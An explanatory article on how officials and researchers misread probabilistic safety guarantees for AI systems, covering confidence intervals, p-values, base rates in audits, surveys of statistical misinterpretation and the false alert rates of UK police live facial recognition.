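# How decision-makers misread probabilistic safety guarantees about AI systems

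## What a probabilistic safety guarantee says and does not say

A probabilistic safety guarantee is a claim about a system's safety that holds with a stated probability, confidence level or error rate. Developers, auditors and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on such claims because they can rarely test a system on every input it will receive. They test a sample and report, for example, that a chatbot complies with between 2% and 4% of harmful requests, at 95% confidence, or that an audit lets through 5% of unsafe systems. The confidence level and the error rate describe how often a procedure errs under stated conditions. A minister or a buyer usually wants to know the probability that a particular system is safe, and may mistake either figure for that probability.

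Nobody knows how often officials make that mistake about AI, because few experiments have tested how they read AI guarantees. Most of the evidence comes from documented cases of people misreading a particular figure, and from experiments with figures from other fields. Some misreadings of AI guarantees are possible but have not yet been documented.

### The terms

Suppose testers send a chatbot 1,000 harmful requests, chosen at random from a large pool, and it complies with 30. The observed rate is 3%, but the true rate over the whole pool may differ. A confidence interval is a range computed from one sample to allow for this difference. Here the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 4%. The 95%, called the confidence level, means that if the testers repeatedly drew a fresh 1,000 requests and computed a new range each time, about 95 in every 100 ranges would contain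 the true rate.

A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, if the hypothesis tested and the model's other assumptions were true. Suppose the developers update the chatbot, and it complies with 15 requests in a fresh sample of 1,000. If the update had changed nothing, a gap this large or larger would turn up in about 2% of such comparisons, so the p-value is about 0.02. This does not mean there is a 2% chance the update did nothing, because the calculation assumes that it did nothing. One principle in the American Statistical Association's formal 2016 statement, reported by Wasserstein and Lazar in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, is that p-values do not measure the probability that the studied hypothesis is true.

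Other guarantees are conditional error rates, which measure how often a system errs on one kind of case. For example, a monitor might raise an alert on 1% of harmless conversations. Calculating what share of its alerts are false also requires the base rate, which is how common the target condition is among the cases examined (for instance, one harmful conversation in every 1,000).

A prior probability is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and a posterior probability is its probability afterwards. An auditor who knows that one in five submitted systems is unsafe can start with a 20% prior that the next one is unsafe, and revise it after seeing the test result. A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated posterior probability, given a model and a prior. For example, a report might state, "There is a 95% probability that the chatbot's true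 compliance rate is between 2% and 4%." This sounds much like the confidence interval above.

### Bayes' theorem and an audit

The probability of A given B can differ widely from the probability of B given A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American deaths in 2000. About 8% of people aged 75 or over died that year, while 57% of the people who died were 75 or over.

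Bayes' theorem connects the two directions. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)]

P(H) is the prior probability, and P(H given E) is the posterior. Suppose an audit passes 5% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones. Let H be "this system is unsafe" and E be "it passed". If one in five submitted systems is unsafe, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a system that passed is unsafe as 0.2 × 0.05 ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is 0.01 ÷ 0.73, or about 1.4%. If four in five are unsafe, the probability is 0.04 ÷ 0.22, or about 18%.

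| | One in five unsafe | Four in five unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Systems submitted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe systems submitted | 200 | 800 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 10 | 40 |
| Safe systems that pass | 720 | 180 |
| Unsafe share of all passes | 1.4% | 18% |

The audit's error rates are the same in both columns, so the difference in base rate alone changes the answer by a factor of thirteen.

A buyer who hears that the audit passes only 5% of unsafe systems might conclude that a system that passes has a 5% chance of being unsafe. This is the inversion error, which confuses the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. The buyer's 5% is more than three times the true figure if one in five submissions is unsafe, but less than a third of it if four in five are, which leaves the buyer badly overconfident in the system's safety.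 The 5% would be correct only if about 49% of submissions happened to be unsafe.

Expressing the risk as odds shows how much the audit itself contributes. A safe system is 18 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one (90% versus 5%), so a pass divides the odds that a system is unsafe by 18, whatever they were before. Odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 72, and odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to 18.

Auditors have good reason to publish the error rates but not the posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the probability of evidence given a hypothesis is usually easier to establish and less subjective than the reverse. An auditor can estimate the 5% by running the audit on systems with known faults. The share of unsafe systems among future submissions is much harder to estimate, and two experts who agree about the audit may disagree about that share.

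Base rates also change while AI systems are in use. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines systems that answer a request only when they are confident enough, and certifies how often the accepted answers are right. One of its test sets, CLINC, contains requests to a virtual assistant, and 6.25% of those in the evaluation pool were outside the assistant's scope. When that share rose to 30% and the policy was not updated, precision fell to 0.753, meaning that 75.3% of accepted answers were correct. An exact correction for the new mix restored precision to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

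### Procedures and particular claims

People misread confidence levels in a similar way, and statisticians disagree about how much harm this does. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) distinguish the procedure from the interval it produces. Before the data are collected, a 95% procedure has a 95% chance of producing a range that contains the true value. Once it has produced a range, such as 2% to 4%, nothing random remains, and the true rate is either inside that range or outside it. Such guarantees are called frequentist because their probabilities are frequencies over imagined repetitions of the procedure.

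Morey and colleagues use the term "fundamental confidence fallacy" for inferring from a procedure's 95% coverage rate that one observed interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. They quote advocates of confidence intervals who make this inference in print. The psychologists Masson and Loftus, for example, wrote that, in the absence of other information, an interval already obtained has a 95% probability of including the population mean. These examples concern psychological data, but such misreadings are common, according to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, had asked whether one could attach the probability to a particular interval, and answered that one obviously could not.

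This distinction matters in practice because the data sometimes show which intervals are likely to be wrong. Morey and colleagues imagine a lost submersible, 10 metres long, with a rescue hatch exactly halfway along it. Two bubbles rise from random points on the hull, and the rescuers use the distance between them as their interval for the hatch's location. This interval contains the hatch half of the time, so it is a valid 50% confidence interval. But if the bubbles surface 9 metres apart, the hatch must lie between them, because each half of the hull is only 5 metres long. If they surface half a metre apart, the chance that the hatch lies between them is about 5%. The 50% figure is correct on average over all pairs of bubbles, but not for either of these pairs.

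A posterior probability is the probability that a particular claim is true, given the observed data. But someone has to supply a prior to calculate it, and people with different priors will reach different answers from the same test.

The two approaches often give nearly the same numbers. Stephens (2023), in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, discusses the statistician Leonard Savage's argument about weighing a potato. If measurement errors follow a bell curve of known width, and the prior is nearly flat around the measurement, the standard 95% confidence interval is also very nearly a 95% credible interval. For example, suppose an AI system's measured safety score rises by 0.5 points after an update, with a standard error (the typical size of the measurement error) of 0.2. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. Someone with no strong expectation beforehand can reasonably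 believe, with about 95% probability, that the true change lies in that range. But someone with good reason to expect almost no change, whose prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, should give the same range a probability of only about 50%.

With a flat prior, the one-sided p-value in this example, about 0.006, is also the posterior probability that the update really lowered the score. Stephens points out that people mostly compute p-values when they suspect there may be no effect at all, which is when a flat prior is hard to defend.

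Stephens treats the common misreading as a hidden assumption about the prior, while Morey and colleagues would have researchers compute credible intervals directly. For safety claims, both views lead to much the same practical advice, which is to ask whether a flat prior is believable. It may be when the claim estimates a quantity nobody has measured before. An auditor who has watched many similar systems fail does not have a flat prior, and when an audit returns only a pass or a fail, the conclusion can depend mostly on the base rate.

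### Three questions for any guarantee

Readers can better understand a guarantee by identifying the event whose probability it gives, the condition it assumes, and the repetitions it covers. For the audit, the 5% is the probability that a system passes, given that it is unsafe, over many unsafe systems that go through the same audit. The guarantee does not give the probability that one particular system is unsafe.

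When a guarantee contains two probabilities, it is harder to tell what each one refers to. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that testers run a system on random inputs and keep updating an upper bound on the chance that the next input triggers a kind of failure they have not yet seen. They stop testing and deploy the system once the bound drops below a threshold. The bound holds only with high probability. In a claim such as "with 95% confidence, the chance of a new kind of failure is below 1 in 1,000", the 1 in 1,000 is a rate over inputs and the 95% is a rate over repeated testing campaigns. It would be a mistake to multiply or merge the two, or to read either as the probability that the system is safe. Test records with no failures also yield bounds with two probabilities, as with driverless cars.

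A probabilistic safety guarantee applies only under specified conditions. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certificate for regulators that a system's failure probability does not exceed a chosen limit. The limit applies only inside a certified operating domain, and the proposal relies on a separate detector to flag inputs outside that domain while the system runs. A regulator who quotes the limit without the domain claims much more than the certificate supports.

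The same test results can support different confidence intervals, depending on which repetitions are meant, and this is easy to overlook. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, analyses 22 large language models on three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on those exact questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The intervals for the wider population are larger because they also account for chance in which questions ended up in the benchmark. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the fixed questions but not in the wider population. A procurement officer who reads only "95% confidence interval" cannot tell which of the two accuracies it describes.

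Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) calculate in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that when two studies are equally precise, the 95% interval from the first has an 83% chance of containing the second's result. A reader might expect 95%, but the second result has its own sampling error. A rate that holds on average over all cases also may not hold for the cases a given user cares about. Statisticians call this average rate marginal coverage when it concerns sets of predicted answers.

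### Assumptions outside the number

Every guarantee depends on assumptions that its stated probability does not account for. Greenland and colleagues describe statistical inference as resting on a "complex web of assumptions" about how people collected the data, analysed them and chose which results to present. A small p-value may mean that the tested hypothesis is false, but it may equally mean that someone broke the study protocol or picked that result out of many because its p-value was small.

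Suppose each attempt at the audit has the advertised 5% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system. If a developer can resubmit the system until it passes, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is about 40%. A buyer who sees only the final certificate can't tell how many attempts the developer made.

Sometimes an interval falls short of its stated confidence level because of its formula. The textbook formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this formula for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In the extreme case, a model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly gets a 95% confidence interval from 100% to 100%. Evaluators can fix this with better methods. For example, when they compare two models,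 an interval built from Fisher's exact test achieves at least its stated confidence level at any sample size.

The assumption that test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use is harder to satisfy. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a self-driving car trained on San Francisco's roads and then deployed in a snowy Boston winter. Engineers who plan for Boston can prepare for snow, but most such changes are impossible to foresee, and it is often impossible even to detect that the assumption has failed. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) adds that sampling may miss rare events, and that engineers struggle to extend a statistical guarantee for one component to a larger system that mixes AI with ordinary software.

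*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) covers tests in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. It lists three conditions for inferring how a system will behave in deployment from its test results. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent the inputs in deployment, and a pass must reflect an underlying safety property rather than the system having learned to pass. A confidence level addresses only the first condition. More tests of the same kind can raise a developer's confidence from 95% to 99.9% without making the inputs more representative or showing whether the system has learned to pass the test.

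## How researchers read confidence intervals and p-values

Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether researchers understand p-values and confidence intervals, usually by showing people an invented result and asking which conclusions follow from it. These surveys do not use claims about AI safety, and most participants were academics or students rather than officials.

### Surveys about p-values

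In a survey published in 1986, Oakes described an experiment with a statistically significant result (a p-value below the usual cut-off) to 70 academic psychologists and asked them to judge six statements about what the result meant. All six were false, but respondents accepted 2.5 of them on average, according to *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues, 2014). When Oakes added a correct interpretation to the list, respondents still accepted about two false statements each, and only about 11% accepted the correct one.

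In *Misinterpretations of Significance*, Haller and Krauss (2002) put similar questions to psychologists at German universities. The respondents were 44 students who had passed a statistics course, 39 professors and lecturers who did not teach statistics, and 30 people who did. The scenario compared a treated group with an untreated one and gave a p-value of 0.01. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, was that the treatment made no difference. Every student accepted at least one false statement, as did 90% of the academics who did not teach statistics and 80% of the statistics teachers.

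*The Null Ritual* (Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch, 2004) compares these results with those of Oakes. The table gives the percentage of each group who accepted each false statement.

| What the result supposedly gives | Inversion error? | German students | German academics not teaching statistics | German statistics teachers | British academics (Oakes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disproof of the null hypothesis | No | 34 | 15 | 10 | 1 |
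| The probability that the null hypothesis is true | Yes | 32 | 26 | 17 | 36 |
| Proof that there is a difference | No | 20 | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| The probability that there is a difference | Yes | 59 | 33 | 33 | 66 |
| The probability that rejecting the null hypothesis is a mistake | Yes | 68 | 67 | 73 | 86 |
| A 99% chance of a significant result in each repetition | No | 41 | 49 | 37 | 60 |

Rejecting the null hypothesis is a mistake only if the hypothesis is true, so, as Gigerenzer and colleagues point out, the probability of a mistaken rejection is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Yet 73% of the statistics teachers thought the p-value gave the probability of a mistake, and only 17% thought it gave the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Some may have been thinking of how often a test rejects true null hypotheses, which researchers control by choosing a cut-off for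 the p-value. Small changes in wording can evidently change the measured rate of the inversion error greatly, so no single percentage in the table deserves much weight.

Explicit warnings did not help much either. In Falk and Greenbaum (1995), Israeli students read an article about these mistakes, but only 13% then chose the option that none of the statements was correct.

### A survey about confidence intervals

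Many critics of p-values have urged psychologists to report confidence intervals instead, partly because they expect people to find intervals easier to understand. Hoekstra and colleagues tested this expectation in the Netherlands with 442 first-year psychology students who had not yet taken a class on statistical inference, 34 master's students and 120 researchers. They later excluded two of the researchers for unclear or missing answers. The team recruited researchers by going door to door in two psychology departments and surveying the audience before a talk at a third university, and almost nobody refused.

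Respondents read that a professor had run an experiment and reported a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for the mean. They marked six statements as true or false, where "false" meant that a statement did not follow logically from the result. They were told that all, several or none might be correct. According to the paper, all six were false. The table paraphrases the statements and shows the percentage of each group who accepted each one.

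| Statement | Inversion error? | First-year students | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true mean is above zero with a probability of at least 95% | Yes | 51 | 32 | 38 |
| The true mean is exactly zero with a probability below 5% | Yes | 55 | 44 | 47 |
| It is probably wrong that the true mean is zero | Yes | 73 | 68 | 86 |
| The true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 with 95% probability | Yes | 58 | 50 | 59 |
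| One can be 95% confident that the true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 | Depends on "confident" | 49 | 50 | 55 |
| In 95% of repeated experiments, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 | No | 66 | 79 | 58 |

Four of the statements make the inversion error of treating the 95% as a probability about the mean, given one result. The statement about repeated experiments makes a different error. It wrongly assumes that the true mean changes from one experiment to the next while the interval stays the same. In fact the mean is fixed, and each experiment produces a new interval.

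First-year students accepted 3.51 statements on average, master's students 3.24 and researchers 3.45. Eight first-year students, three researchers and none of the master's students rejected all six statements. Researchers who rated their statistical experience highly did no better than the others, with a correlation of 0.04 between experience and the number of statements accepted.

Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would accept three of the six statements on average and reject all six about 1.6% of the time. The first-year students came close to this, accepting 3.51 on average, with 2% rejecting all six. That is unsurprising, since nobody had taught them what a confidence interval was. The researchers' similar answers are more worrying, because researchers publish and read these intervals.

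### The dispute over the survey

The psychologists Miller and Ulrich replied in 2015 that many respondents may have understood confidence intervals but used the word "probability" loosely. Their argument appears in *Confidence intervals?*, a Psychonomic Society essay on the debate. If someone tosses a coin, covers it and asks for the probability of heads, people say 50%, even though the coin has already landed. Miller and Ulrich think people are imagining a long run of tosses. Respondents who accepted a 95% probability for the range from 0.1 to 0.4 may likewise have been thinking of a long run of samples. Miller and Ulrich also quoted textbooks in which respected statisticians write of being 95% confident in a particular interval.

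In *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2015), Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, who ran the survey, replied that one interval belongs to many different long runs of intervals, which contain the true value at different rates. For example, ten people with an average score of 0.25 and a standard deviation (the typical spread of scores) of 0.21 yield a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.4. Suppose we then learn from a reliable source that the standard deviation in the whole population is 0.15. The sample overstated the spread by a factor of 1.4, which made the interval unusually wide. Among intervals from samples that overstate the spread by this much, 99.8% contain the true mean. Both 95% and 99.8% are correct long-run rates for the same interval, so anyone who wants to attach a single rate to it has to choose between them.

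The covered coin is an easier case because nobody has information that distinguishes this toss from the others. The essay also questions whether people who answer 50% have a long run in mind. They may be stating how strongly they believe the coin landed heads, which is a Bayesian use of probability.

Morey and colleagues also checked whether the answers fitted the charitable reading. If it were right, informed respondents should have accepted every statement except the one about repeated experiments, which is false on any meaning of "probability". Only 7 of the 151 master's students and researchers (5%) answered that way, while 63% accepted the statement about repeated experiments. Many also contradicted themselves. If the mean has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4, it must have at least a 95% probability of being above zero, but only 51% of those who accepted the first statement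 accepted the second.

Another weakness of the survey is that respondents had no correct statement to choose and no way to say "I don't know". Two researchers in Madrid objected in 2016 that such a design cannot separate mistaken beliefs from guesses. They noted that if every statement had been true, the same habit of answering "true" would have made untrained students look well informed. They added two statements they considered correct to the original six and gave all eight to 313 first-year students and 158 master's students. The first-year students accepted the supposedly correct and incorrect statements at about the same rate, which suggests they were mostly just inclined to say yes. The master's students favoured the correct ones somewhat more but still accepted many of the others. When 144 of the master's students were allowed to mark the answers they would rather have left blank,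 12.5% marked all eight.

The Madrid researchers concluded from this replication that misinterpretation was less widespread than the Dutch survey suggested, but Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers, in *Improving the interpretation of confidence and credible intervals*, describe its results as very similar to their own. One of the replication's two "correct" statements gives a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4, which is false by the original survey's standards. The replication therefore cannot settle whether the posterior reading is a mistake.

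Some of the criticism is right. "95% confident" is a stock phrase for reporting an interval, so accepting it is weak evidence of misunderstanding. Saying that a mean of exactly zero is probably wrong is also defensible, since few real effects are exactly zero. But the researchers still accepted an average of 2.0 of the other four statements, the number expected from tossing a coin. The survey is therefore good evidence that most of these researchers could not reliably say what the 95% refers to, but weaker evidence that they firmly believed any particular wrong interpretation, because their answers were too inconsistent.

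### Later surveys and textbooks

Surveys outside Dutch psychology found similar errors. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* covers a Chinese study of 362 people, about 90% of whom accepted at least one false statement about a confidence interval. The same team, Lyu, Xu and colleagues, then surveyed 1,479 people in many fields and reported in *Beyond Psychology* (2020) that most misread both p-values and confidence intervals, whatever their degree, field or career stage. Most were also confident in their wrong answers, which matters if officials rely on experts to notice such mistakes.

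There is less evidence about people outside universities, and most of it concerns medicine. In *Performance of Orthopaedic Shoulder and Elbow Surgeons on a Biostatistical Knowledge Examination*, only 9.1% of the surgeons correctly interpreted a 95% confidence interval and its statistical significance, though the researchers warn that confusingly worded questions may explain some of the wrong answers. In an earlier test of doctors training in internal medicine, the figure was 11.9%. *Is the p-value properly interpreted by critical care professionals?* found that many intensive-care doctors and respiratory therapists knew too little about p-values, and that this was more common among those without training in research methods. Hoekstra and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Lecoutre, Poitevineau and Lecoutre in which even professional statisticians at pharmaceutical companies accepted false statements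 about significance tests.

Textbooks probably contribute to the problem. Hoekstra and colleagues examined 23 introductory statistics books that universities regularly use, and found at least one wrong interpretation of confidence intervals in 21 of them. Fourteen attributed a probability or confidence to a particular interval, although it applies to the procedure that produces intervals. Only four books contained a correct definition. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers judged the books by their own strict standard.

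The posterior reading is nearly as old as confidence intervals. According to the Psychonomic Society essay, Neyman explained his theory at the US Department of Agriculture in 1937. The economist Milton Friedman asked him whether being right in a given percentage of cases was the same as the true value having that probability of lying between two particular limits, and Neyman said it was not.

### Four intervals for one submarine

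In the full version of the lost submersible example, by Morey and colleagues, four statisticians on the rescue ship each propose a different 50% confidence interval for the hatch. All four intervals are centred on the midpoint between the bubbles:

- The fixed-width interval extends 1.46 metres either side of the midpoint, because the midpoint falls within that distance of the hatch half the time.
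- The bubble-to-bubble interval runs from one bubble to the other.
- The trimmed interval is the same as the bubble-to-bubble interval unless the bubbles are more than 5 metres apart. It then leaves out every location where the hatch cannot be.
- The Bayesian interval starts from a flat prior, rules out the impossible locations and takes the middle half of what remains.

Suppose the bubbles surface at 1 metre and 1.5 metres along a line on the water. No bubble can surface more than 5 metres from the hatch, so the hatch must lie between −3.5 and 6 metres. The bubbles give no reason to prefer one part of this 9.5-metre stretch to another. The bubble-to-bubble interval covers only half a metre of it, so its chance of containing the hatch is about 5%.

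If the bubbles instead surface at 0.5 and 9.5 metres, the hatch must lie between 4.5 and 5.5 metres, because the bubbles came from near the two ends of the hull. The table compares the intervals in the two cases.

| 50% interval | Width, bubbles 0.5 m apart | Chance it contains the hatch | Width, bubbles 9 m apart | Chance it contains the hatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-width | 2.9 m | 31% | 2.9 m | 100% |
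| Bubble-to-bubble | 0.5 m | 5% | 9 m | 100% |
| Trimmed | 0.5 m | 5% | 1 m | 100% |
| Bayesian | 4.75 m | 50% | 0.5 m | 50% |

These chances do not depend on a prior. They are long-run frequencies too, taken over all pairs of bubbles that are equally far apart.

The trimmed interval is the best of the four by the usual standard of confidence interval theory, because it excludes wrong locations most often. But bubbles at 1 and 1.5 metres give the same trimmed interval, 1 to 1.5 metres, as bubbles at −3.5 and 6 metres. The chance that the hatch is inside it is about 5% in the first case and 100% in the second. The rescuers have only one attempt, and a captain who hears only "1 to 1.5 metres, with 50% confidence" cannot tell which case applies.

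The bubbles example is artificial, but researchers publish intervals with a similar fault. Morey and colleagues examine a confidence interval for the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from differences between groups. In their example, the average scores of three groups of ten people happen to be closer together than chance would usually make them. The 68% confidence interval for the share runs from 0 to 0.01. This narrow interval looks like precise evidence that the groups barely differ, but 30 people are too few to provide such evidence. If the averages were very slightly closer together, the interval would contain only zero. A Bayesian interval from the same data is much wider.

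An evaluator who compared three versions of an AI system on a few tasks each could get a narrow interval and report that the versions are almost equally safe. This would resemble the more familiar mistake of treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect.

### When the misreading is harmless

Some people defend reading probabilities into particular intervals. *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Bayesian Salvation*, an essay that attacks Morey and colleagues, argues that a method's long-run success rate is a good reason for confidence in a single result. Gamblers use long-run frequencies this way when they judge their odds in one game of roulette. The essay also objects that Bayesian intervals depend on priors, which researchers can choose to get the answer they want. Even the statistician Robinson, who wrote several papers on the problems with confidence intervals, thought the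 intuitive reading of them was "not entirely misleading", as Morey and colleagues acknowledge.

Calculations support this view for many ordinary estimates. The chatbot tested on 1,000 harmful requests had a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 4%, and a Bayesian who started with a flat prior would get a 95% credible interval of about 2.1% to 4.3%. A minister who thinks there is a 95% probability that the rate lies between 2% and 4% has made a conceptual mistake, but the mistake is unlikely to change any decision.

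The chatbot's interval is safe to read this way partly because the sample is large and nothing about it shows that the interval is unusually good or bad. This reading is less safe with a small sample, even for a simple average. A sample of ten observations may happen to vary only 70% as much as the population. The standard 95% interval will then be too narrow, and only about 89% of such intervals contain the true average. An evaluator who runs an AI agent ten times and gets strikingly similar scores therefore has some reason to suspect that the interval is too narrow.

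Reading a confidence interval as a posterior probability also requires a believable flat prior. *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Bayesian Salvation* quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman's example of an imaginary study of a small health effect. The study estimates an odds ratio of 3.0, meaning that exposure triples the odds of a disease, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 8.2. With a flat prior, the Bayesian interval is the same. But Gelman notes that real odds ratios are much more likely to be near 1.1 than near 8.2, so the flat prior gives far too much weight to huge effects.

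Suppose experience with similar exposures suggests that 95% of true odds ratios lie between about 0.56 and 1.8, with most of them close to 1. A rough calculation that combines this prior with the study's result, on a logarithmic scale, lowers the best estimate from 3.0 to about 1.3. The probability that the true odds ratio lies between 1.1 and 8.2 falls from 95% to about 76%. Someone who took the published interval at face value would be too sure that the effect was real and would greatly overestimate its size.

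The misreading can do much more harm when a test gives a yes-or-no answer about something rare. Gigerenzer and colleagues consider HIV screening among people in no known risk group, of whom about 1 in 10,000 is infected. In their example, the test detects 99.9% of infections and gives a false positive for 1 in 10,000 uninfected people. If the null hypothesis is that a person is uninfected, a positive result has a p-value of 0.0001. A doctor who made the inversion error would tell a patient who tested positive that the chance of being uninfected was 1 in 10,000, when by Bayes' theorem it is about 1 in 2.

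## False alerts in police facial recognition

A police officer who receives a live facial recognition alert is in much the same position as a doctor whose low-risk patient tests positive for HIV. Cameras scan people walking past, and software raises an alert when a face resembles one on a watchlist. Very few passers-by are on the list, so even rare errors can make up a large share of the alerts. British police forces publish a "false alert rate", but it does not measure that share.

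### How the system raises an alert

Before a deployment, officers compile a watchlist of photographs, mainly of people wanted by the police or the courts and of offenders under court-imposed conditions. The software finds each face in the live video, turns it into a numerical template and compares it with every photograph on the list. Each comparison produces a similarity score between 0 and 1, and a score that reaches a chosen threshold triggers an alert. The British Transport Police (BTP), which polices the railways, explains on its website that an officer then compares the camera image with the person and decides whether to speak to them.

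A similarity score of 0.64 does not mean there is a 64% chance that two images show the same person. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, tells legislators that some police systems use an "accuracy threshold of 0.6". A reader could easily take this to mean that the system is right 60% of the time, though that misreading has not been documented.

The most detailed British test is *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), a report by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. About 400 volunteers, mostly hired extras and police cadets, mixed with crowds in London and Cardiff and walked past police cameras about 4,000 times in all. The laboratory later ran the saved video against a list of 178,000 police photographs of other people to count false alerts. It repeated this with the volunteers' photographs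 added to count how often the system recognised them.

| Threshold | Passes on which the system recognised a listed volunteer | Passes that caused a false alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% |

A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones. A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because every extra photograph is another chance of an accidental resemblance. The test list was far longer than any the police had used, so Mansfield scaled the results down. For a list of 10,000 at a threshold of 0.60, with slightly different settings, the expected rate was about 1 false alert per 6,000 people.

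Police can count false alerts during a real deployment, but they cannot count the wanted people the system missed. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the official guidance for British forces, says police can measure the recognition rate only by sending known people past the cameras.

### Ten errors and several rates

London's main force, the Metropolitan Police (the Met), reported that its 203 facial recognition deployments between September 2024 and September 2025 scanned 3,147,436 faces and produced 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*). The false alerts were about 0.0003% of faces scanned, but about 0.48% of alerts.

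| Ten false alerts as a share of | Rate | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 3,147,436 faces | 0.0003% | 1 in 315,000 |
| 2,077 alerts | 0.48% | 1 in 208 |
| 203 deployments | 4.9% | 1 in about 20 |

The Metropolitan Police's press release, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), gives only the first of these rates. That is the right rate for a shopper who wants to know the risk of being wrongly flagged on one walk past the cameras. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's use of the technology, makes a similar point in Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. She thinks the media overlook the benefit that everyone else can "go peacefully on their way".

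An officer who has just received an alert instead needs to know what share of alerts are false, because the person on the screen is not a random passer-by. That rate is also low. By the Met's own count, about 99.5% of its alerts that year were correct, so an officer who confused the two rates would have been much too certain of each alert, though rarely wrong.

The official guidance allows a much worse result. The College of Policing defines the false alert rate as the number of false alerts divided by the number of people who pass the cameras, and advises forces to keep it at or below 0.1% in most scenarios. At exactly 0.1%, the Met's year of scanning would have produced about 3,150 false alerts and 2,067 correct ones, so about six in ten alerts would have been wrong.

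Police have also described the rate of false matches per face scanned as though it were the rate per alert. In August 2025 Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* quoted a police statement that in 2024 "only 1 in more than 33,000 potential matches" proved inaccurate. A potential match normally triggers an alert. But The Guardian's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition* (2025) reports 26 false matches in 2024, which would imply about 860,000 potential matches. That could plausibly be the number of faces scanned that year, but it could not be the number of alerts. Anyone who took the statement literally would have thought the alerts far more reliable than they were.

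Campaigners prefer to divide false alerts by total alerts, which for years gave a very high error rate. Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil liberties group, counted 150 false matches among the Met's 175 matches since 2016. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one correct one. The error rate was 0.081% per face and 87.5% per alert. South West Londoner compares that 87.5% with a rate of 0.56% for 2025. The 2020 figure rests on only eight alerts, but the longer record supports the conclusion that the system has improved greatly.

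The rate per alert is also hard to measure, because someone must decide which alerts were correct. In 2019 researchers from the University of Essex could confirm only eight of 42 matches with "absolute confidence", and Davies (2019) reported this as a claim that 81% of the people flagged were innocent. But only 22 of the matches had led to a stop, according to Big Brother Watch, and 14 of those were wrong. Some of the 20 people who were not stopped may have been on the watchlist.

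Some alerts recorded as correct may also be mistakes. Big Brother Watch says the Metropolitan Police has sometimes recorded a match as true although officers never stopped the person. The force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) now lists confirmed and unconfirmed true alerts separately, and one of the eight alerts at a Hammersmith deployment in January was unconfirmed. If just ten of the 2,067 "correct" alerts in the annual figures were mistakes, the share of alerts that are false would double.

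A correct alert also does not always lead to an arrest. The Met made 962 arrests in the year, fewer than half the number of alerts. Big Brother Watch objected that most people flagged were not wanted for arrest. This is a fair point about how police use the system, but it is weak evidence that the system is inaccurate, because the watchlist includes offenders whom officers only want to check.

### A pilot with no correct alert

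In February 2026 BTP began a six-month pilot at London railway stations. By late June its cameras had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false alert rate was about 0.0003% per face, almost the same as the Met's, even though the pilot's only alert was wrong. Three years earlier, Big Brother Watch had warned that a deployment could scan 100,000 people, produce 17 false matches and no true ones, and still have an error rate of only 0.017%.

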